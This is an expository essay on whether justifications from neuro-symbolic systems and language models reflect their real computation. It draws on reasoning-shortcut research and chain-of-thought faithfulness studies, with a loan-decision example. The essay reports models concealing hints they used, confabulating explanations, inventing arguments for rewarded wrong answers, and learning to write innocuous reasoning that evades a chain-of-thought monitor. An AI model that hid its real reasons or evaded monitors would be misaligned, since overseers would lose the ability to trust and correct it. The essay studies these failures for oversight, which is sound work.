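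This protection disappears when one network reads both images together. Three of the four combinations have the label 0 under "and", and the network can swap or merge them without changing any label, so 3³ = 27 of the 256 possible readings fit. The bank's lending rule has the same structure, since one combination leads to approval and three lead to refusal. A network that reads the whole file at once therefore has 26 possible shortcuts besides the correct reading, including the one that gave the woman a false reason.

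The damage shows when someone uses the facts for a new purpose. Suppose the overseer of the exclusive-or system adds a rule to raise an alarm if the first bit is 1. If the reader has learned to swap 0 and 1, the system raises the alarm when the first image shows a 0 and not when it shows a 1. Until then, all its answers were correct. Given images of a 1 and a 0, it would have reported that the bits differ because the first is 0 and the second is 1, which is a valid proof of a correct answer. The overseer could have caught the swap by comparing one justification with its images, but not by checking answers, however many she checked.

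### Pedestrians read as red lights

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with a self-driving car. The car's network detects green lights, red lights and pedestrians, and a rule makes the car stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Because either one triggers a stop, a network that labels every pedestrian as a red light will stop the car correctly every time, but its justification for stopping for a pedestrian would be that the light is red.

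Engineers then reuse the network in an autonomous ambulance, with an added rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency. When the ambulance comes to a pedestrian in the road, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the new rule lets the ambulance drive on. Every rule is correct, and the engine applies each one correctly.

Even this simplified task has many such readings. Three yes-or-no facts give eight combinations, and the car may go in only one of them, when the light is green, no light is red and nobody is in the road. The other seven all mean stop. The network can read each of these seven as any of the seven and still stop, so 7⁷ = 823,543 readings produce the right action in every situation, and all but one are shortcuts. This count assumes that the network reads the whole scene at once and is flexible enough to learn any of these readings.

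Shortcuts can also undermine formal verification. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when the network outputs "pedestrian", but if the network labels pedestrians as red lights, the proof doesn't guarantee that the car will stop for people.

Marconato and colleagues stress that shortcuts are harmless to someone who only wants accurate answers that obey the original rules. Problems arise when people read the justifications or use the concepts under different rules, and an overseer has to do both.

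### Right answers from wrong facts

A network may not learn a shortcut that exists, so Marconato and colleagues tested in 2023 how often networks do. They used DeepProbLog and two alternatives: Semantic Loss, a training penalty like the one in the bank's penalty-trained network, and Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. One task was to give the parity of three bits (whether the number of 1s is odd). The other was to add two handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The training data covered every combination of bits or digits. For each method, they trained systems until they had 30 that were nearly perfect at the task, then checked how many had learned a shortcut.

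On the parity task, all of them had. On addition, the share was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. When the researchers changed the systems to read each bit or digit separately, the share fell to zero for every method on both tasks.

The zero for parity is partly due to the number of bits. If one shared reader swaps 0 and 1, all three bits flip and the parity changes, so training on the labels rules out the swap. With two bits, the swap would leave the parity unchanged, so training would not rule it out.

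Reading each digit separately was also not enough when the training data had gaps. In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, the systems were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. A system that reads 2 as 3 and 8 as 7 still gets 2 + 8 = 10 right, and the training data had no pairs of one even and one odd digit that would have revealed the error. The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes. The system uses 21 yes-or-no facts about each scene to decide whether moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right are possible. They scored both the actions and the facts by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a system finds most true instances and reports few false ones.

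| Task | System | F1 for answers | F1 for facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

Random guessing among ten digits would get about 10 percent of them right. Scores near zero therefore mean that the systems misread the digits consistently, as we would expect from a shortcut. A justification from one of these systems would almost always have given a correct sum but the wrong digits.

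The driving result is harder to interpret. A network that the researchers trained directly on labels for the 21 facts scored only 60.3 on them, which means many of the facts are hard to recognise or poorly labelled. Shortcuts can account for the gap between 39.4 and about 60, but probably not for the rest of the shortfall. Still, the errors fit the pattern expected from shortcuts, because for some actions the network that scored 39.4 reported the same set of facts for every scene.

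### What it costs to fix the meanings

The obvious remedy is to label the facts as well as the answers. In the exclusive-or task with separate reading, one labelled image is enough to distinguish the correct reading from the swapped one. If one network reads both images together, it can misread each of the four combinations independently, so all four need labels. In the worst case, the 21 facts in BDD-OIA would require labels for 2²¹, or about two million, combinations. Developers could use a large pretrained model to supply the labels more cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models can get even basic concepts wrong.

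On BDD-OIA, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's F1 for facts from 39.4 to 60.5 and lowered its F1 for actions from 71.4 to 68.2. The labels failed for left turns because annotators had marked the facts needed for a left turn as absent in many scenes, and the network learned to do the same. What the network reports therefore depends partly on the annotators' accuracy. Even when a concept is labelled correctly, its numerical value can carry information beyond the named concept, which researchers call leakage.

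Other remedies, such as reconstruction, try to do without labels. In reconstruction, a second network has to redraw the input from the reported facts plus details such as handwriting style. If the reader reports both 3s and 5s as 4s, the second network cannot reliably redraw the original digit, so training discourages the merger. But reconstruction does not discourage swaps, because the second network can learn to draw a 0 whenever the reader reports a 1. In the exclusive-or task with joint reading, reconstruction cuts the 16 fitting readings to four, three of which are still shortcuts.

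An entropy penalty requires fewer resources. It pushes the network to use all possible concept values about equally often across the data set. This discourages the network from reporting the same digit for every input, but does not reward it for reporting the right digits. The comparison below shows the F1 for facts on MNIST-EvenOdd when Marconato and colleagues added these remedies separately and together.

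| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy worked, and some made results worse. Reconstruction alone lowered the F1 for sums from 98.1 to 76.3 in Logic Tensor Networks. Semantic Loss scored above 99 on sums throughout, but never above 61.5 on facts with any combination of remedies. The researchers suspect this is because a separate neural layer predicts the sum, so the sum need not depend on the reported digits. An overseer therefore has particular reason to distrust the facts such a system reports.

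Reading each object separately was the most effective remedy in the first experiment and needs no labels, but it requires input that divides neatly into objects. Two digits are easy to separate, but a street scene first needs a program to locate each car and light, and that program can make mistakes. A loan file is even harder to divide because it has shared payslips.

Developers can also choose examples and tasks that allow fewer wrong readings. A digit reader trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data removes every shortcut, because 5 + 5 = 10 determines the value of 5, and the other sums then determine 4, 3 and 2. These examples need no concept labels, but somebody has to know which examples are missing.

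Training on two tasks at once has a similar effect. In another experiment by Marconato and colleagues, with only a few digit pairs, systems that learned sums alone scored 0.0 on the digits. Systems that learned products alone scored between 37.6 and 78.1, and those that learned both scored at least 98.3. However, not every second task helps. If the reader that has seen only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 must also say which digit in each pair is larger, it can still answer both tasks correctly while misreading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1.

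An extra rule can sometimes stop a network from using a symbol for the wrong thing. For example, adding the rule that a red and a green light never appear together prevents the car's network from labeling a pedestrian as a red light when the light is green. Finding such a rule takes expertise, and some tasks, such as addition, have none because stricter rules would change the task.

Another option is to rename each concept after training, using some labelled examples to work out what it means. This would completely repair the swapped exclusive-or reader, but it wouldn't help a network that reports both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, because renaming a concept can't separate the two.

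### A few examples to anchor each concept

Concept labels become much cheaper if a few examples can fix a concept's meaning. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this with prototypes. Their network turns each input into a point in a space with many dimensions. The prototype for "3" is the average of the points for a few images that people have labelled as 3s. The closer a new image lies to that prototype, the more probable the system considers it to be a 3. If z is the new image's point and p_c is the prototype for concept c, the probability of c is

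exp(−‖z − p_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − p_c′‖²),

where the sum runs over all the competing concepts c′. An image whose squared distance is 1 from the prototype for "3" and 3 from the prototype for "8", with no others nearby, gets a probability of about 0.88 of being a 3.

In an ordinary hybrid system with a few labels, the labels affect training only when a labelled image comes up. On the other images, only the rules and the final answer guide the network, so it can still learn a shortcut. With prototypes, the adjustment for every unlabelled image also depends on how close that image is to the labelled ones.

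With one labelled example per concept, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's F1 for facts from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a logic task about images of geometric shapes. The supporting theory assumes that the inputs for each concept form a separate cluster in the network's space, which is plausible for handwritten digits. The inputs for "stable job" might not, since a civil servant's contract and a plumber's tax returns look very different. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significant improvements on BDD-OIA, but the overview by Marconato and colleagues lists prototypes among the methods that fail to prevent all shortcuts there.

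### Flagging what remains ambiguous

If developers cannot remove a shortcut, they can at least warn the overseer about it. A method called bears trains several readers for the same task to differ from one another while still getting the answers right. In the driving task, one reader might label pedestrians as red lights and another might label red lights as pedestrians. When the system averages their outputs, both labels become uncertain, but "green light" stays certain because all the readers agree on it. According to Marconato and colleagues, 5 to 10 readers are enough in practice. A newer method, NeSyDM, trains a single network to represent the same uncertainty and does as well or better in experiments.

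Such warnings would be valuable because ordinary hybrid systems do not give them and tend to assign very high confidence to concepts they have learned wrongly. The loan engine's 0.9 for "stable job" is therefore little evidence that the symbol stands for a stable job.

Part of the reason is how probabilistic engines calculate. When the exclusive-or system is given a 1 and a 0, the training data don't determine whether the correct reading is 1, 0 or 0, 1. A system that represented this uncertainty would give each reading a probability of 0.5. But if the engine treats the two bits as independent, the closest it can get is giving each bit a 0.5 chance of being 1. It then assigns 0.25 to each of the four combinations, including 0, 0 and 1, 1, so the probability that the bits differ falls to 0.5. It should be 1, because the bits differ in both plausible readings. A system like this can only get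 its answers right by committing to one reading. Both bears and NeSyDM avoid the problem by representing whole combinations of facts.

An overseer who sees "red light 0.5, pedestrian 0.5" knows not to rely on either word. Developers can also use the flags to decide which concepts to pay people to label, and in experiments this required fewer labels than standard selection methods. Agreement among the readers is weaker evidence than disagreement, though, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

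### Testing the rules before training

Engineers can find some shortcuts before training a network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes one method. The engineer writes down the constraints that the rules and training examples impose, along with the intended meaning of each network output. A solver then looks for any other assignment of meanings that satisfies every constraint.

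In one example, a network has to tell apart four symbols that stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training data show only that the first and fourth add up to 3, and so do the second and third. A solver finds eight one-to-one assignments that fit, seven of them shortcuts. If a person labels the first symbol as 0, the fourth must be 3 and only two assignments remain. Labelling the second symbol as 1 as well leaves only the correct assignment.

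A program can automate this repair by adding a label to rule out each shortcut the solver finds. It needs at most as many labels as there were shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues also show that checking only for swapped pairs can miss shortcuts. Suppose the only constraints on three symbols are that the second is one more than the first and the third is one more than the second, with 0 following 2. The intended reading is 0, 1, 2. Swapping any two values breaks a constraint, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 both fit. A single label removes both shortcuts.

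The search can become very slow. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of constraints allows a shortcut is as hard as some of the hardest standard problems in logic, which no known method always solves quickly. An older tool, countrss, estimates the number of shortcuts instead, but assumes that the system reads each concept separately.

A clean result also needs careful reading, because Takemura and colleagues consider only one-to-one assignments by default. One of their examples uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Only the correct one-to-one assignment fits. But a network could read both 2s and 4s as 3s, and 3s as 2s, and still get the last two sums right, as 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. The program can search for such merged readings if the engineer asks it to. An overseer should insist on this search, because Marconato and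 colleagues report that networks often merge concepts in practice.

If the wider search finds no shortcut, a network that gets every training answer right must also have the right concepts for the cases those constraints cover. If it finds one, the network may still have learned the intended meanings, but only labelled examples can show whether it has. The test also requires explicit rules before the system goes into use. The bank can supply its lending rule in advance, but not rules that a language model drafts, and perhaps mistranslates, when an applicant's file arrives.

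## Justifications that language models write about their own decisions

A bank could also replace the loan engine with a language model that reads the applicant's file, decides, and gives its reasons. The reasons might mention a stable job and a prior default, as the engine's trace does. But unless a separate solver computes the answer, no line of code connects those facts to the decision. The same network produces the decision and the reasons, and only experiments can show whether one depends on the other.

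Researchers often assume that the reasoning a model writes out reflects its actual computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on models that write out their reasoning. About 22% of the papers based a method or a safety argument on this assumption, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

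A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. A chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes before its answer, becomes part of the input for that answer and can change it. An explanation that someone requests after the model has answered comes too late to have affected the decision. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats chains of thought and free-text explanations as different forms of explanation, with different strengths and weaknesses.

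An explanation written afterwards may still be true, but the model has to compose it from scratch, and a familiar account will often fit the answer better than the real one. Barez and colleagues describe a study that traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the network performed a calculation, while another part used something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as schoolchildren do, and left out the lookup table.

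Reasoning written before the answer can also mislead, because the model computes its answer from the whole input, not only from the reasoning it has written. Suppose a model is finding the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the long side is 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the change. A reader who used the written value would get 33, but the model answers 30. Barez and colleagues report that such unstated corrections are frequent in multi-step mathematics.

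Some researchers trace the mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its actual computation partly to the way these networks work. Many components run at once, and several may reach the same result by different routes, but a chain of thought can describe only one of them. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working, the model still gave 12 as the square root of 144. Much of the direct evidence for this account comes from small models, so it may not carry over fully to larger ones.

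### The hint test

Researchers usually don't know what produced a model's answer, which makes it hard to check the reasons the model gives. The hint test addresses this by introducing a known influence. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question and notes the model's answer, say D. She then asks the same question with a hint added, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, since nothing else in the prompt has changed. She reads the chain of thought only in cases where the model switched. It passes if it mentions relying on the hint and fails if it justifies C on other grounds.

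In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, would mention a hint they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. For more troubling hints, such as a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

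At these rates, a loan officer would learn little from a chain of thought that mentions no improper factor. Suppose the applicant's postcode improperly decides 100 of 1,000 loan applications, and the model mentions the postcode in 25 of those 100. The officer sets those 25 aside, leaving 975 files whose reasoning looks clean, but the postcode still decided 75 of them. Reading all the reasoning has reduced the share of improper decisions only from 10% to 7.7%.

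The Anthropic team also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a hinted wrong answer. The models learned to choose it in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings their chains of thought mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, the models often made up arguments for the wrong answer.

### The thinking text and the visible answer

Reasoning models produce a thinking text and the answer that users normally see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 12 open-weight models. The study paired 498 questions with six kinds of misleading hint and kept the 10,506 responses in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

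| Text that mentions the hint | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

Models differed widely in how often they mentioned the hint in the thinking text but left it out of the visible answer. In 819 such responses from GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the thinking texts mentioned the hint, but none of the visible answers did. Qwen3.5-27B dropped the mention in only 19.6% of cases. When the hint was an expert's opinion, 58.8% of responses mentioned it in both texts, but hints based on leaked or unauthorised information mostly appeared in the thinking text alone.

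Young counted a mention whenever a text contained a keyword for that hint. A text that brings up the professor only to disagree with him therefore counts, and common keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" will sometimes appear by accident. Comparing his 88% for thinking texts with Anthropic's 25% doesn't show that models now disclose hints more often, and Young notes that the choice of classifier can shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. The gap between the two kinds of text is more reliable because he used the same keywords for both, though thinking texts are much longer and so more likely to contain a match.

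A letter to the applicant corresponds to the visible answer, so it is probably a poorer record of the decision than the thinking text. The bank's overseers would need the thinking text, but suppliers of closed models often withhold it.

### Reasons that researchers inserted

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, examined the text models write before and after an answer in a single experiment. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which nearly always include Einstein. They then repeated the request, but began the model's thinking text with their own sentence giving a reason to leave Einstein out. The model continued from that sentence as though it had written it. Some of the inserted reasons were plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and others were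 extreme, such as a hatred of humans. Finally, the researchers asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected name on the list, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Expected name on the list, extreme reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Expected name on the list, plausible reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
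| Later explanation gives the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Later explanation gives the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted sentences changed the lists, so reasoning written before an answer can help produce it. The explanations written afterwards omitted the extreme reason in over 90% of cases overall and gave respectable reasons instead, such as a wish to cover a range of fields.

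The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues seem to have asked why the name was missing even when it was on the list. They report 30,000 follow-up questions for 30,000 altered runs. If R1 disclosed the inserted reason only in runs where it had dropped the name, its rate would be 5.1/73.6, or about 7%, for extreme reasons, and 35.3/56.4, or about 63%, for plausible ones. R1 would still rarely disclose extreme reasons, but it would disclose plausible ones in most of those runs. Also, because the researchers wrote the inserted reasons, a model that fails to repeat them is not quite hiding reasons of its own.

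Even a model's account of what the user asked for can be wrong. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered the internal states of six reasoning models after they received a request for a haiku, to make them treat another topic, such as a supernova, as the one requested. In all six models, the planted topic appeared when the model had to quote the request word for word.

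### Leaving a cause out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test treats incomplete explanations as false ones. Any short text must leave out most of what a large network computes. In their replication with three small models, the test classed at least 80% of chains as unfaithful, yet many of those chains passed other tests. In one of these, the researchers replaced the whole chain with three dots, and the chain passed if the answer changed.

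They also looked at what happens when a model writes several chains for the same question. If c of n sampled chains mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k chains drawn from them does is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 mentions in 10 chains, a single chain has a 20% chance of mentioning the hint, but a set of four has a chance of 1 − 70/210, or 67%. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model came close to 90% with 16 chains, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or took the form of black squares beside the answers, extra chains hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava infer that many of the missing mentions of the professor are gaps in an otherwise relevant account.

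That may be right about the models, but a loan officer normally gets one chain per applicant, so she can't tell which influences would have come up in the other 15.

They found that a hint can affect a decision through a chain of thought that never mentions it. For example, an applicant's postcode might lead the bank's model to write that their income looks insecure, and the model might then refuse the loan because of that sentence. The chain is partly faithful, because the sentence contributed to the refusal. But the officer who reads it will check the payslips and never think of the postcode. Leaving out the real cause can therefore make the system as hard to correct as inventing a false one would.

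### Removing steps and concepts

Another approach is to delete part of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did this one sentence at a time for 16 models. On mathematics problems, removing a sentence changed the answer 87.5% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini but only 4.8% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. On medical questions, it changed Claude's answer less than 2% of the time.

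Basu and Chakraborty call text decorative if it neither improves accuracy nor contains steps that matter. They test a step by deleting it and checking whether the answer changes. Low scores on this test are weak evidence about the text as a whole, because a model can often recover a deleted fact from the next sentence or from the question. Writing out its reasoning raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on mathematics by 94 percentage points, but deleting any one step changed the answer only about 1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the text's structure helped, rather than its content, but the result would be the same if the content helped and the text repeated itself. Deletion can also make a step look more important than it is. Barez and colleagues point out that reasoning with a missing step may be unlike anything the model would write, and the model may then behave unpredictably.

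When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, its reasoning chains grew from 12.3 steps to 17.6, but the share of steps that affected the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its computation directly. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation ending in 4. Tracing its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. A careful reader could have caught the bad arithmetic by redoing it, but would have had to guess what caused the error.

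Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, measure whether an answer depends on the same internal features as the reasoning. They run the model twice on each question, once with an immediate answer and once with the chain of thought first. At the point where the model gives each answer, a sparse autoencoder breaks its internal activity down into features. This is a second network that represents the activity as a combination of a few features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The researchers find the features active in both runs, subtract them from the run with the immediate answer, and calculate

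Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features).

If the probability of the answer falls from 0.9 to 0.2, Δp is 0.7, which means the answer relied heavily on features that were also active after the reasoning. A Δp near zero suggests the reasoning may be a rationalisation.

The experiments covered five models and four sets of questions. Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability much more than removing the same number of other active features, which had almost no effect. The effect was generally largest in the middle-to-late layers. The number of shared features poorly predicted the effect of removing them, since cases with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than average to show an above-median effect. Some features that affected the answer did not appear in the written reasoning.

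The method provides less evidence about justifications than its name suggests. It uses only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought, so it leaves out the cases where the reasoning changed the answer. Because both runs are about to give the same answer, some of the features they share may also only represent that answer. Removing those features would lower the answer's probability however the model had reached it.

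*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) proposes a more practical tool, a classifier that learns how a model's internal activity develops in faithful and unfaithful chains of thought by comparing pairs of them. It is meant to show where a new chain departs from the faithful pattern, which could warn an overseer about a particular decision. But a bank that rents its model from a supplier can't inspect the weights, and the more detailed methods are hard to apply to large models.

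### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The best defence of reading a model's chain of thought is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, which compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without any working, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. If the model can do a task only by working it out on the scratchpad, overseers should be able to read that working.

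METR gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. A correct answer therefore showed that the model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer outright, and others were puzzles that the model had to solve. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue.

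METR also had another model read the reasoning and judge whether a run had used a clue, without seeing the clue itself. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. In the postcode example, a detector this accurate would catch about 99 of the bank's 100 tainted decisions and wrongly flag about 34 others. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the unflagged decisions would be tainted.

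The bank shouldn't expect detection to work this well. METR's detector probably had an easy job, because a model that reaches the right answer to a problem it can't solve by itself will leave an obvious gap in its working. A postcode that tips a borderline application may leave no such gap. It is also a simple influence that takes no working out, and models fail to mention simple influences most often.

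METR's definition of faithfulness is also too lenient for a justification. In one of its illustrations, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. METR counts this as faithful in a relaxed sense because the whole calculation is there. That standard is sensible for someone watching for misconduct, but a justification should also be truthful about where its premises came from. METR also checked whether models mentioned the clue, which is a stricter test, and found them unreliable even with complex clues.

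The Anthropic team found less faithfulness on harder questions. This seems to contradict METR's finding, but Anthropic varied the difficulty of the question while the hint stayed easy to use, and METR varied the difficulty of the clue. Other work broadly supports METR's account. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews evidence that models depend more on their written reasoning when a problem requires more computation and when developers have trained them to reason, and that larger models without such training often bypass it. On easier tasks, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) calls "performative".

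Researchers disagree about whether the hint test still works on recent models. METR found that, without special prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, and Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic has since said that its newer models use hints too rarely for the test to be informative. Later checks suggest that this is overstated, because newer Claude models still switch to hinted answers, though less often when the hint is wrong. The open-weight models in Young's study chose the hinted wrong answer in roughly 30% of about 35,000 responses, which provides plenty of cases for testing those models.

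The scratchpad argument also depends on models continuing to write readable reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its new model GPT-6 Astra could evade chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

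### Citations added after the answer

A citation can be correct without being faithful, because a document can support a statement that the model made on other grounds. Readers can look up cited documents, which makes a system that provides them seem safer than one that offers only prose, but finding support in a document doesn't establish that the model relied on it.

Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant because of a pattern it learned in training, and the software then searches the lending manual for a passage to cite. It finds a section that requires borrowers to have a secure income, and the loan officer confirms that the section supports the refusal. The citation is still a rationalisation, and if the bank relaxes that section, the model will go on refusing the same people.

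The bank can test for this in much the same way that researchers test chains of thought. It can replace the passage with one that says the opposite and run the case again. If the model relies on the manual, its decision should change. Deleting the passage is a weaker test, because an unchanged decision would prove little. The manual may repeat the rule elsewhere, or the model may know it from training. A system that decides first and searches afterwards can't pass the replacement test, because its decision is fixed before it reads the passage. A system that retrieves the passage before deciding might pass, but it may not use what it retrieves.

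### Training models to report their own computation

The Anthropic team tested whether training a model on hard mathematics and coding problems would also make its reasoning more faithful, since a model that relies more on its chain of thought might include more of its reasoning there. The rate at which the model mentioned hints at first rose by 63% relative to the starting level on one set of questions and by 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% and 20%, even with much more training.

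Results from other groups conflict. Barez and colleagues cite Chua and Evans, who found that R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same training in reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty cite Han and colleagues, who found that rewarding models only for correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. Part of the conflict may come from differences in what the tests measure, since a model can depend on every step it writes and still omit other influences on its answer. In Basu and Chakraborty's own tests, removing a step changed the answer over 90% of the time for two R1 models on mathematics, yet R1 mentioned only 39% of the hints it used in Anthropic's test.

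Other methods reward the report directly. Basu and Chakraborty, for example, reward a model when individual steps in its report affect its answer. This should discourage padding, but it does nothing to make the model disclose a cause it left out. They also found that models whose steps had more effect on their answers were more easily swayed by a user's opinion.

Barez and colleagues describe a method by Hase and Potts that rewards a chain of thought if it helps a second model predict what the first would do with a changed input. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but its explanation cites low income. The second model would predict an approval for a well-paid applicant with the same postcode. The bank's model would refuse him, so the explanation would get no reward. This test comes close to what an overseer needs, although it works only for changes that somebody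 thinks to try. According to Barez and colleagues, an earlier attempt by Tanneru and colleagues to penalise inconsistent explanations had only partial success, and on complex problems the models often went back to plausible explanations that did not reflect the real causes.

Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can make that reasoning more misleading. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Baker and colleagues in which a model's reward depended partly on a monitor that read its chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the behaviour that the monitor was supposed to catch. A bank would risk the same outcome if it rewarded its model whenever loan officers accepted the model's reasons, because false reasons would earn the reward as long as the officers accepted them.

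## Language models joined to solvers and rule bases

A bank that doesn't trust a language model to make lending decisions can still use one with a solver. The model translates the lending policy, and then each applicant's file, into formal logic. The solver derives the decision, and a language model turns the proof into a letter.

Several systems from 2023 set this pattern. Logic-LM sends the solver's error messages back to the model so it can correct its formulas. LINC has one model produce several translations and uses the answer the solver reaches most often. Faithful Chain-of-Thought has the model write its reasoning partly as code, which a separate program runs. Translation into a formal language, or formalisation, turned out to be the weak point. *CPUNeSy* (2026) calls one-shot formalisation brittle and lists later systems that check and repair the formulas in a loop.

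### What the solver guarantees

Only the solver's step carries a guarantee, which is that the decision follows from the formulas the solver received. Marra and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the formulas capture it. The solver will still be needed even if translators improve. *Position* (2026), which argues for pairing neural networks with exact checkers, notes that the checker still certifies the result when a language model supplies its input. If a neural judge replaces the checker, soundness becomes probabilistic.

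Suppose the bank's policy is to lend to anyone with a stable job and no default in the last five years. A correct formula would be

approve(a) ↔ stable_job(a) ∧ ¬∃d [default(a, d) ∧ years_since(d) ≤ 5],

but the model leaves out the time limit and writes

approve(a) ↔ stable_job(a) ∧ ¬∃d default(a, d).

A bank's lending policy disregards defaults after a set time, but the formal version given to the solver omits that limit. A woman with a stable job applies for a loan eight years after her only default, and the solver refuses her because of it. The proof is valid and every fact in it is true, but the refusal is wrong. Because the bank formalises its policy once and reuses it, everyone with an old default will be wrongly refused too. An auditor can find the mistake by reading the formal rule, if she remembers that the policy had a time limit.

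The model can also mistranslate the applicant's file. If the file mentions that her brother defaulted on a loan, the model may attribute his default to her, and even a correct policy formula will then produce a refusal. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) classes this as a mistranslation involving the wrong entity. The paper's other main error types are omission, such as the missing time limit, and fabrication, where the model adds a premise that is not in the text.

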